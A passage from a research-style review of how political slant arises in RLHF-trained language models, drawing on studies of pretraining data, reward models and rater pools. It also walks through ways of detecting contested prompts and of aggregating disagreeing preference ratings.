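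A reward model's leanings can come partly from the language model it is built on, not only from its raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes any systematic tilt in a learned reward as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". That would follow if the reward model had unlimited data and capacity.

Christian and colleagues measured broad values rather than support for parties, so their figure of 100,000 pairs doesn't apply directly to political slant. Political preferences may be even harder to overwrite, because general preference datasets contain few political pairs.

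Not all reward models lean left. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven of them with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. The models agreed most with people from the South who had less formal education, and less with people at either ideological extreme. The ranking of political groups by agreement was similar across the models.

The method may help explain this result. Elle converted reward scores into percentages for each possible survey answer. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers produces nearly equal percentages, which resemble a group with mixed opinions more than a group of committed partisans. The study is therefore weak evidence that reward models share Southerners' views, and a reason not to infer a model's politics from a single test.

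### When the slant appears in training

If raters caused most of the slant, it should appear or grow sharply when developers train on preferences. Olmo 3, a family of open models, is the best place to check this because its developers released the training data and intermediate versions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of Olmo 3's training texts, and of two other models' pretraining data, as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

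| Training data | Share with a political lean | Left-leaning texts per right-leaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, range across four datasets | 4.5–6.2% | 1.7–2.6 |
| Olmo 3: examples of following instructions | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3: preference pairs | 2.3% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning texts outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage, but the imbalance was greatest in the example answers used to train a model to follow instructions, before any preference training. The count for preference pairs is also hard to interpret, because a left-leaning answer pushes the model left only if it wins its comparison, and the count doesn't show which answers won.

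Ceron and colleagues also asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites. Olmo 3 leaned toward positions such as more environmental protection and a larger welfare state both before and after instruction training. Across eight policy areas, the correlation between the training texts' stance and the model's stance was 0.91 after pretraining, 0.96 after instruction training and 0.93 after preference training. These correlations cover only a few policy areas and don't prove that the texts caused the model's stances, but they suggest that much of its leaning was set before ratings entered the process.

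Khetan and Khetan's results suggest the same thing. On their scale, Qwen scored 25.7 without instruction training and 26.1 with it, but this is only one pair of models.

Evidence about countries suggests the opposite. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft. They compared seven models before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, including instruction and preference training. Six of the seven were close to neutral beforehand, but most took clearer sides afterwards. Qwen 2.5 went from slightly disfavouring China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1.

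All three Western developers' models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese developers' models moved towards it. With only seven developers, a pattern this strong could arise by chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also used the size of the shifts was significant (p = 0.032). The comparison can't show that human raters were responsible, despite the paper's title, because post-training also includes example answers and company rules, and all of these may reflect the developer's country.

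Fulay and colleagues cite 2023 work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models were further left after fine-tuning than before. This also suggests that post-training affects models' political leanings.

Some of the apparent change may come from how the models are tested. A model that has only been pretrained often fails to answer a question as asked, so its erratic answers can make it look neutral. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their pretrained models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't reveal. Ceron and colleagues likewise found that models' stances were weaker and less consistent before instruction training.

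Research on other biases shows that several training stages can contribute to them. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found bias in 17.8% of its measurements of a pretrained Olmo 3 model. Instruction training roughly doubled that share, and later stages, including preference training, raised it further. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a tendency to favour harmless options in another Olmo model. The tendency hardly changed during instruction training but jumped during preference training.

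A sister model that also went through preference training showed no such jump. Its preference pairs compared good and bad reasoning, whereas the first model's compared chatbot answers. Preference data can therefore create a new leaning, but only if the pairs reward it. A dataset with few political pairs may have little effect on a model's politics, unless raters' judgements about other matters, such as tone or caution, happen to favour one side.

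### Slant beneath a neutral answer

Post-training can also make a model's answers more balanced. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model often took a side, though not always the same one. It described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege" and the public health insurance proposal Medicare for All as a disaster. After post-training, it described abortion as a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides.

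Tam also examined the model's internal activity. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, she had previously identified a pattern in it that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Post-training reduced the range of this partisan signal across the 84 sentences by more than three-quarters. But the pattern remained, and earlier experiments had shown that artificially strengthening it made the model produce partisan text again. Tam concludes that post-training taught the model not to express partisanship but didn't remove what the model had learned about it.

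The comparison has limits. Tam derived the pattern from the post-trained model, so it may not measure partisanship as well in the original model. Meta, the model's developer, used example answers and DPO rather than reinforcement learning. The study can't separate the effects of the example answers from those of DPO, and it covers only one small model from 2024.

Tam suggests that the format of political tests may partly explain why models that give balanced answers still score as left-leaning. Many of these tests require a model to agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out the balanced reply it would otherwise give. If Tam is right, raters could have rewarded balance quite successfully while hardly changing the model's forced choices.

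### Company choices and the remaining role for raters

Developers may also introduce slant through their decisions. They write the rating instructions, choose the example answers and decide which raters to keep, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of making models helpful and harmless themselves produce a left-leaning model. On that view, a model would lean left even if its raters were politically balanced and followed the instructions faithfully.

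The lean may not be inevitable, since Grok was the only model in PoliticsBench that didn't lean clearly left. xAI designed Grok to have a distinctive voice, and the model's published instructions tell it to seek a truthful, non-partisan viewpoint when a question demands a partisan reply. But Grok's scores varied far more between scenarios than most other models' did, and outsiders can't tell how much of its difference from the other models comes from its instructions, its training data or its raters.

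The evidence best supports pretraining text as the source of the slant's direction, at least for Olmo 3, and post-training probably strengthens the slant. The facts may account for some of the slant on topics such as climate change, but not on value questions. Raters could add to the slant, but none of the comparisons between training stages separates their influence from that of the example answers and company rules.

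A developer could isolate the raters' influence by having a left-leaning pool and a right-leaning pool judge the same preference pairs under the same instructions, then training a separate copy of the same model on each pool's judgments. A consistent political difference between the copies would come from the raters, while a lean they shared would have to come from something else, such as the original model, the instructions or the answers being compared.

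## Can contested questions be recognised before they are rated?

Developers can find political subject matter fairly cheaply before anyone rates it. Finding the questions that divide raters along party lines is harder, and only a pilot with people from each side measures that division directly. Any policy that treats contested questions differently depends on this sorting step, and there are four main ways to do it:

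| Method | What it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed topic list | Prompts on listed subjects | Ignores wording and misses new disputes |
| Classifier or language model that labels prompts | Prompts that fit a written definition | Many false alarms when contested prompts are rare |
| Pilot with raters from each side | The partisan gap itself | Needs many raters per item |
| Model that predicts disagreement | Texts like those that divided earlier raters | Can't tell partisan disagreement from other kinds |

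### Topic lists and labelling models

A fixed list, such as the one OpenAI drew from party platforms, is easy to publish and criticise, but matching prompts to it by keyword works badly. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model to find political messages in 4.3 million public chatbot conversations. A keyword list found only about half of the conversations the model had marked as political and flagged many that the model had not.

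Even a correct topic label is a poor guide to whether people will disagree. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, raters agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy (alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it portrayed immigrants negatively (0.43 to 0.49). Most political prompts also ask for practical help. Zu classed 65% of political messages as requests for information, 13% as drafting, 12% as work on documents, such as summarising or translating them, and only 9% as expressing an opinion or arguing a case. The contested share could be larger than 9%, because a request for information can concern a contested fact, such as whether immigration raises crime.

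A language model can apply a narrower definition than "political". Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, did this with preference data from LMArena, a leaderboard website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. The researchers sorted 135,634 comparisons by topic and gave the 2,895 about history and geopolitics to three language models. Each model judged whether the prompt was politically sensitive and whether each answer took a side, and the researchers used the majority verdict. This identified 1,158 prompts involving political or historical disputes.

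Only 139 of the 2,316 answers to those prompts (6%) took a side. Answers took a side 21.5% of the time when the prompt asked for a value judgement, such as whether Israel or Palestine was right, and 6.5% of the time when it was about political leaders, policies and historical events. Visitors showed no clear preference for or against answers that took a side. In 81 comparisons where one answer took a side and the visitor picked a winner, that answer won 54% of the time (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%).

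Three people checked the models' labels on 278 answers. Agreement between their majority verdict and the models' labels (alpha 0.73) was higher than agreement among the three people (0.58), though majority verdicts naturally agree more than individual ones do. They did not check the choice of the 1,158 prompts. Half of the checked answers were the 139 that the models had marked as taking a side, so the check is also weak evidence of how many the models missed. If just 5% of the other 2,177 answers also took a side, the true number would be nearly 250. The definition of taking a side included propaganda and the evasion of events such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so the label mixes partisanship with inaccuracy.

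### Why most flagged prompts may be neutral

The 1,158 prompts make up about 0.9% of all the comparisons. The true share of contested prompts is probably higher, because Jung and colleagues searched only one of their 53 mid-level categories, and a prompt about abortion could have been classified under philosophy and ethics. But they are clearly rare, which makes them hard to identify accurately.

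Suppose that 1% of 10,000 prompts are contested, and that a classifier flags 95% of the contested prompts (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the neutral ones (its specificity).

| | Contested | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged prompts, or 16%, are contested. If the developer sends flagged prompts to a balanced panel, about five-sixths of the questions the panel rates will be neutral. If the developer drops them, it will lose only 5% of the neutral data, but that 5% probably consists of neutral prompts that resemble political ones, such as questions about tax forms.

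Tests on balanced samples hide this problem. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of politicians' social media posts, compared controversy classifiers on 100 controversial and 100 non-controversial posts. On such a sample, 95% of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct.

Zu's test set was also far more political than ordinary conversations. People judged 43% of its 3,000 messages to be political, including 77% of those the language model flagged. The model wrongly flagged 21% of the non-political messages. It can't have made errors at that rate across all conversations, because it found political content in only 3.3% of those in the largest dataset. The non-political messages in the test must have been unusually hard to classify, so the test doesn't show what share of the model's flags are correct in ordinary use.

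One remedy is to narrow the search first, as Jung and colleagues did. In their history and geopolitics category, 40% of the prompts involved disputes. At that rate, 93% of the example classifier's flags would be correct. However, the classifier is never applied to contested prompts in other categories.

### Separating the partisan gap from other disagreement

In a pilot, equal numbers of raters from each side judge a sample of items before the main work begins. The overall split is not enough to identify a contested item. Suppose ten raters from each of two parties compare two answers about gun control, then two answers about which necklace makes the better gift:

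| | Gun control | Necklace |
|---|---|---|
| Party X raters who prefer answer A | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Party Y raters who prefer answer A | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All raters who prefer answer A | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Partisan gap | 80 points | 0 points |
| Matching pairs within a party | 80% | 44% |
| Matching pairs across parties | 18% | 50% |

Both items split the raters 10–10, but only the gun control item divides the parties. With two equally large groups, the variance of the ratings separates into two parts:

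total variance = average variance within each party + (partisan gap / 2)²

For gun control, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 (64%) lies between the parties and 0.09 within them. For the necklace, all 0.25 lies within the parties.

Small pilots produce large gaps between the parties by chance. If party made no difference and every rater was equally likely to choose either answer, ten raters from each side would show a gap of 40 percentage points or more on about 12% of items. Pooling many items on the same topic gives a more reliable result, but the gaps can cancel out when averaged because a party may favour answer A on one item and answer B on the next.

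Comparing agreement within and across groups avoids this difficulty. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A result near 1 means that group membership makes little difference, and a higher result means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether a result could be chance, the researchers randomly reassign the raters' group labels many times and count how often the recalculated figure is as extreme as the real one. The ratings stay in place, so the test accounts for each person having rated many items.

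In Pandita and colleagues' study of cable news comments, this ratio was fairly close to 1 for each party, but it was 1.43 for Republican women and 0.73 for Republican men. A pilot that records only party can therefore miss differences within each party. A pilot should also report results by topic, because an average over thousands of comments can hide a few that split the parties sharply.

Language models that play partisan raters would be cheaper than people, but they exaggerate the division between parties. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three models answer American surveys as people of a given age, race, party and other traits. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among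 real people. Opinions within each party were also too uniform. A simulated pilot could therefore make mildly political questions look sharply partisan. Developers can correct the gap by matching each party's simulated answers to real survey totals, but this requires a survey of real people on the same questions.

### Predicting disagreement from the text

A model trained on earlier ratings can estimate how much people will disagree about a new item. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried this with comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only about 0.3 to 0.45.

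Zhang and Çöltekin also measured how far raters fell into two opposing camps:

opposition index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

One comment joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news was acceptable that day. Three raters called it inoffensive and three offensive, which gives it the maximum index, 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. For items with an index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Such items were rare in the training data, and Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some of the opposition came from the raters' ideology and experience, which a comment's text does not reveal.

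Predicting the index better would still not isolate political disputes, because the gun control and necklace items would both score 1. Features unrelated to politics also affect disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of texts, and only length was significantly associated with disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models that predict a range of scores to rank the prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests, by how divisive they were. Of the top 50, 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 16% were unclear requests.

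People can disagree widely about politically trivial questions. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) defines contention as the chance that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting views, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. When everyone holds one of two views, with shares p and q, contention is 4pq. It was 0.89 for the 2016 American presidential vote and 0.88 for a poll about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues therefore propose measuring a topic's importance as well.

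### Hard cases

"Why does the council waste so much money on buses?" is about transport, a neutral topic, but it assumes a political conclusion. The experts whom Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* tended to decide first what kind of answer a prompt called for, then check how the answer handled the prompt's assumptions. Comparing a prompt with a list of topics involves neither step. The answers can also be the source of the dispute. If the prompt asks for a poem about winter, one of the two poems might mock climate activists. Developers therefore need to check the prompt and both answers.

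Whether a settled fact that one party rejects counts as contested depends on whose views the developer measures. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues cite surveys from 2014 in which 98% of American scientists said that living things had evolved, while 31% of American adults said that living things had always existed in their present form. If everyone else in each survey took the opposite view, contention was about 0.08 among scientists and 0.86 among the public.

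*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) points out that gun control divides Americans but Danes barely debate it. Contention can also differ between places under the same government. In the United Kingdom's Brexit referendum, it was close to 1 overall but only 0.16 in Gibraltar, where 96% voted to remain in the European Union. A label should therefore name the country or region it applies to.

**Issues that change over time.** A list or classifier built to recognise contested questions will miss later shifts until someone updates it. In the early 1970s, fewer than 20% of Americans wanted to legalise marijuana, so contention was low. It peaked when support reached about half, around 2012, and then began to fall. These figures measure how divided Americans were, not whether they divided along party lines. Partisanship can also change quickly. Face masks were mainly a medical subject in 2019 but a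 partisan one in the United States a year later. A single event can also change what users write. Zu found that American users' political messages expressed more opinions and stronger feelings just after the result of the 2024 presidential election, while messages from other countries showed no such change.

### Who decides what counts as contested?

When researchers define contested questions, their own country's politics can determine which questions qualify. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used a language model to select controversial topics for training data. The instructions limited the selection to topics with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics and excluded regional conflicts without one. The dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir would probably be excluded, but it would fit Jung and colleagues' category of geopolitical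 conflicts.

Expert panels are an alternative, and Goldfarb and colleagues choose theirs to include a range of professional and intellectual perspectives. Two experts judging the neutrality of AI answers about the news reached an agreement of 0.72 (alpha). If experts still disagree after a larger group has considered a case, a majority vote settles it, so who is on the panel can decide the hardest cases. Polls and pilots let the public decide instead, but then a party can make a well-supported finding "contested" by rejecting it.

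A serious objection to labelling questions as contested is that the label can make a fact look like a matter of opinion. If developers reward balanced answers on every contested topic, a model may learn to present the safety of childhood vaccines as an open question. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls the same fault in journalism false balance. Its example is a report that treated Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii as merely a reasonable conclusion, on the grounds that nobody had proved he was born elsewhere.

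Labels used in AI testing can create similar pressure. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes instructions for an automated test of overconfidence. They list "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" as a contested topic, alongside the cause of the Bronze Age collapse, and say a well-calibrated model should hedge on such topics at least 67% of the time. But trials can measure inflammation, and if they gave a clear answer, a model that reported it plainly would fail the test.

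Models don't always give false balance when users challenge an established finding. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with prompts that expressed scepticism about science, and none shifted towards scepticism. One, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly. These models had already been trained, so the experiment doesn't show what models learn when training rewards balance on topics labelled contested.

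Developers could reduce the risk by using one label for whether the evidence settles a question and another for whether political groups divide over it. Someone would still have to judge the evidence, and people who distrust fact-checkers may distrust that judgement too.

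## Should ratings on contested questions be dropped, given less weight or kept as a split?

For value questions, developers should usually keep the split, because the ratings measure that division of opinion. For contested facts, a split may only show how common an error is, and processing the ratings differently can't correct the error without outside evidence. Dropping the ratings doesn't make a model neutral, and giving them less weight is mostly a weaker form of dropping them.

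| Option | What the reward model learns about a contested question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ratings | Whatever carries over from the original model and other topics | A slant that nobody chose |
| Give the item less weight | A mixture of its own ratings and what carries over | The same slant, in weaker form |
| Give some raters less weight | The view of the raters who seem reliable | Mistaking the larger party for the more accurate one |
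| Keep the split | How many raters preferred each answer | Treating errors as legitimate opinions |
| Train a reward for each group | What each group prefers | Telling each side what it likes |

### Dropping the ratings

Users will still ask the model about gun control even if developers drop every rating on the topic. Its answers will then depend on its pretraining text, the example answers used to train it to follow instructions, and ratings on other topics.

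Dropping these ratings would discard little data if other preference datasets contain as few political texts as Olmo 3's. But an imperfect filter can introduce a slant. On a test set of American news articles, the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. At those rates, filtering a dataset with 1,000 texts of each kind would leave 410 left-leaning texts and 250 right-leaning ones. The difference was smaller on web documents, where the classifier recognised 89% and 81%.

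Dropping every rating on a contested question might still not produce a neutral reward model. Most of the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on true and false statements leaned left even when the training data contained no political examples, and larger models usually leaned further. The lean came from the original models or carried over from training statements about other subjects, unless the wording of the test statements explains it.

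Preference data can weaken what a reward model inherits from the language model it is built on, but slowly. Christian and colleagues examined two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, whose developers had used a training method that preserves more of the original model. After more than 630,000 preference pairs, the two still differed clearly in their values. A developer who drops the ratings on a topic gives up the most direct way to change what the reward model inherits on that topic.

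Dropping the ratings also lets the two answers' scores drift apart, whereas an even split would keep them close. Suppose a reward model trained on other topics scores one answer about gun control half a point higher than the other. With β at 5, a language model that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving the favoured one 92% of the time. To prevent this, developers would also have to leave gun control out of the prompts they use for reinforcement learning. Training on other prompts could still shift the model's political answers, because all its answers depend on the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

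Dropping ratings on contested questions makes most sense if the raters are more slanted than the model would be without their ratings. To find out, a developer would need to train one version of the model with those ratings and one without, then compare their political answers. The comparison should cover several languages, because Bladon and Bent found that the language of the prompt could strengthen a preference or reveal a hidden one.

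### Giving contested items less weight

A developer can also keep the contested items but count them less. Let p be the share of raters who preferred answer 1, s the share that the reward model predicts, and w the item's weight. The item then adds this penalty to the total that training tries to reduce:

loss = −w [p log s + (1 − p) log(1 − s)]

The slope of this loss with respect to the score gap is w(s − p), which is zero when s equals p, whatever the weight. If 66% of raters preferred answer 1, the best prediction for that item alone is 66%, whether the item has full weight or a tenth of it. The weight changes only how strongly training moves the prediction towards 66%.

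Weight matters because a reward model uses the same parameters for many questions. A very simple reward model might have a single score for directness and apply it to every question. If 90% of raters prefer a direct answer to a cautious one on a question about a common painkiller, but only 30% do on a question about a childhood vaccine, the model still has to predict the same share for both. With a weight of 1 on the painkiller question and w on the vaccine question, the model's best prediction is (0.9 + 0.3w) / (1 + w).

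| Weight of the vaccine question | Predicted share preferring the direct answer, on both questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0 | 90% |

Giving ratings on contested questions less weight protects the painkiller prediction, but it also makes the model treat vaccines more the way raters wanted it to treat painkillers. That could be an improvement if the raters were cautious about vaccines because of a false belief, but a loss if they had a good reason.

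A larger reward model can learn that the two questions differ, so the weight matters less. The weight still has some effect because training usually stops before the model fits every item. Christian and colleagues, for example, made two passes through their data.

### Changing the target instead

To make a reward model less confident about a contested question, a developer has to change the target, p. A majority label sets the target to 100% or 0%, while a soft label sets it to the share of raters who preferred answer 1. Keeping every rating as a separate record has the same effect as a soft label. If 66 of 100 raters prefer answer 1, their separate penalties add up to

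−66 log s − 34 log(1 − s)

which is 100 times the soft-label loss for p = 0.66. For this item alone, the options compare as follows:

| Treatment | Target | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | Grows without limit |
| Soft label | 66% | 0.66 |
| Soft label at a quarter of the weight | 66% | 0.66 |
| Soft label moved halfway towards 50% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Dropped | None | Depends on other items |

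A soft label needs enough raters per item to estimate how opinion is split. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), a study of safety ratings for 990 conversations, found disagreements with 15 to 25 votes on each side that a panel of three to five could easily have missed. Three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 25% of the time if the public is evenly divided, and 37% of the time if it is divided 70–30, nearly always on the majority's side. A developer who uses panels this small and keeps only unanimous items will therefore record many contested questions as settled.

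Soft labels also ignore how strongly people feel. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, imagine an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60% approval. On a yes–no scale they look identical, but on a finer scale the abortion ratings might cluster at the extremes. The researchers point out that several well-known RLHF projects collected graded judgements, then reduced them to wins and losses.

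Kagrecha and colleagues tested how useful finer ratings are by asking 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used some people's answers to predict those of 19 others, comparing an adjusted average with a small neural network that could learn each person's habits. For instance, if someone who is usually harsh gives a mildly negative score, other people's scores will probably be fairly positive.

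When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18. With five-point answers, it needed about ten. For predictions closer to what a reward model learns, it needed 29% fewer ratings with five-point answers, not counting the extra ratings needed to train it. In the researchers' example of a project with 10,000 items, the total fell by 20%, from 200,000 ratings to 160,000.

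Participants described their own attitudes instead of comparing chatbot answers, and the researchers had no information about their politics. The study therefore shows that finer ratings can make the split easier to estimate, but not whether the method would work equally well for each party.

### Giving more weight to reliable raters

Developers can also give more weight to raters who seem reliable. A common method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no reference answers. It estimates the correct answers and the raters' reliability together:

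1. Take the majority answer to each item as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each possible answer when a given answer is correct. This table of rates is the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probable answer to each item, relying more on raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*CROWDLAB* (2022) explains how to turn a rater's confusion matrix into a single reliability score by averaging the rater's estimated accuracy over the possible correct answers. On true-or-false items, a rater who is right with probability *a*, whichever answer is correct, gets a voting weight of log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, zero for one who guesses, and −2.2 for one who is right 10% of the time. A vote with a negative weight counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

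Giving less weight to unreliable raters works well when errors are specific to individual raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were usually wrong. With five raters per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered the correct label 94.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote. When the simulation replaced the two bad raters with mediocre ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

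Political blocs can make the method fail badly. Suppose seven raters from party X and three from party Y judge a batch of contested statements. The parties always hold opposite positions, each party is right about half the time, and each rater gives their party's answer 90% of the time. Every rater is therefore right about half the time. But party X wins nearly every majority vote, so the method rates X's members as about 90% reliable and Y's as about 10% reliable, and counts Y's votes in reverse. If all seven X raters answer "true" and all three Y raters answer "false", the method treats this as ten reliable raters agreeing and puts the odds that the statement is true at 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion to one.

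No one can detect the mistake from the ratings alone, because the estimates would fit them equally well if every estimated answer were reversed and the two parties' reliabilities were swapped. The method favors party X only because it starts from the majority vote. It also assumes that raters make errors independently of one another, given the correct answer. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which introduces an evaluation method based on the same assumption, acknowledges that correlated biases and social influence can violate it.

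Adding neutral items makes the error less extreme but spreads its effects. Suppose 80% of the items are neutral and every rater is 90% accurate on those. Party Y's raters then match the estimated answers 74% of the time, so each of their votes has a weight of about 1.0, compared with 2.2 for party X's. If four X raters and six Y raters later judge a contested statement, party X's answer wins by 8.8 to 6.3.

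A rater's apparent reliability can also depend on who else judged the same items. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a careful rater who will look doubtful because three of the five others rating the same items are very unreliable. An accurate rater could look unreliable in the same way if the others rating the same items are mostly committed partisans.

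Test questions with known answers avoid this circularity, but neutral test questions reveal little about partisanship. In the example, raters from both parties would score 90% on a neutral test and receive equal weights, so the larger party's answer would still prevail on nearly every contested item. Neutral tests can still identify skills that also help on contested questions, such as the numerical ability that helped people read political data in Stagnaro and colleagues' study.

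Developers could instead estimate each rater's reliability separately for each topic. Without reference answers, this would make the bloc problem worse, because no neutral items would moderate the estimates. With reference answers, the test needs as many facts that are awkward for one party as for the other. A rater who is right about 95% of the facts that suit their party and 55% of the awkward ones would score 75% on a balanced test, but 87% if four in five facts suited their party.

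Topic-specific tests also require many questions. A score of 75% on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so testing ten topics with even that much precision would take 200 questions per rater. No such test is possible for value questions, such as those about abortion, although the Dawid–Skene method would still produce a "correct" answer to them.

### Keeping the split in a single model

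The most direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026). The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven open models on the ratings with DPO. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

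| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each item | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each item | −0.146 |
| Only items with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But some of the differences probably come from the amount of data. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered 1,761 items, and raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the items, so only about 260 would be unanimous.

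Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare, because both produce one label per item. But each item had only about three raters, using a five-point scale. There is no majority if an item has two raters who disagree, or three who choose different points. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that the researchers broke such ties at random. That may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater. The experiment is good evidence for keeping graded ratings, but weaker evidence that minority views in particular improved the models. It also had an agreed goal, lower toxicity, whereas no comparable score could show which model answered best about abortion.

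Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). This is close to the two-pool experiment that would isolate the raters' influence, and it shows that raters' politics can change a trained model. But emotional awareness isn't a political position, so the result doesn't show that the raters moved the models left or right. Liberals disagreed widely among themselves about toxicity (alpha 0.39), as did conservatives (0.33), so even a model trained on one side's ratings blends many views.

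Recording only the winning answer can also hide that people accept more than one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963, so either answer can be right. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three people who could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support.

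That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different approaches. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. But Chua and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is.

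A reward model trained on every rating could give both answers similar scores, so it wouldn't necessarily discard the less popular one. The loss is greatest when developers keep only the more popular answer or train the language model heavily on small score differences. On a contested factual question, the answer most people accept can be false.

### Separate rewards for groups or individuals

A single reward model can't favour different answers to the same prompt for supporters and opponents of gun control. A developer could instead train one reward model for each group. In the earlier two-group example, group A's model would favour answer 1 by 2.2 points, and group B's would favour answer 2 by the same amount.

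*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on 530 people who had supplied ratings for the original PRISM study two years earlier. The participants talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the standard model, the second had a description of the participant in its instructions, and the third had learned from everybody's PRISM ratings. The fourth had learned from the same ratings but also had a short numerical code for each participant, fitted to that person's choices.

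| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Average rating compared with the standard model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings achieved about three-quarters of the gain from personalised training. The researchers found no significant change in the models' relative popularity when participants discussed controversial topics. Each person had supplied only about 45 ratings on average, mostly about other matters, so the personalised model had little information about anyone's politics. Participants also chose their own topics, which may have helped the pooled model. If people who ask about a topic tend to want similar answers, the pooled model can suit them without data on each individual.

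The experiment measured whether people liked the answers, not whether they were accurate, which matters when the facts are contested. Suppose answer 1 in the gun control example is accurate, the two groups are the same size, β is 1, and the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With a pooled reward, everyone gets the accurate answer half the time. With separate rewards, group A gets it 90% of the time and group B gets it 10% of the time. The average is the same, but most of the errors now go to group B, whose members already believe them.

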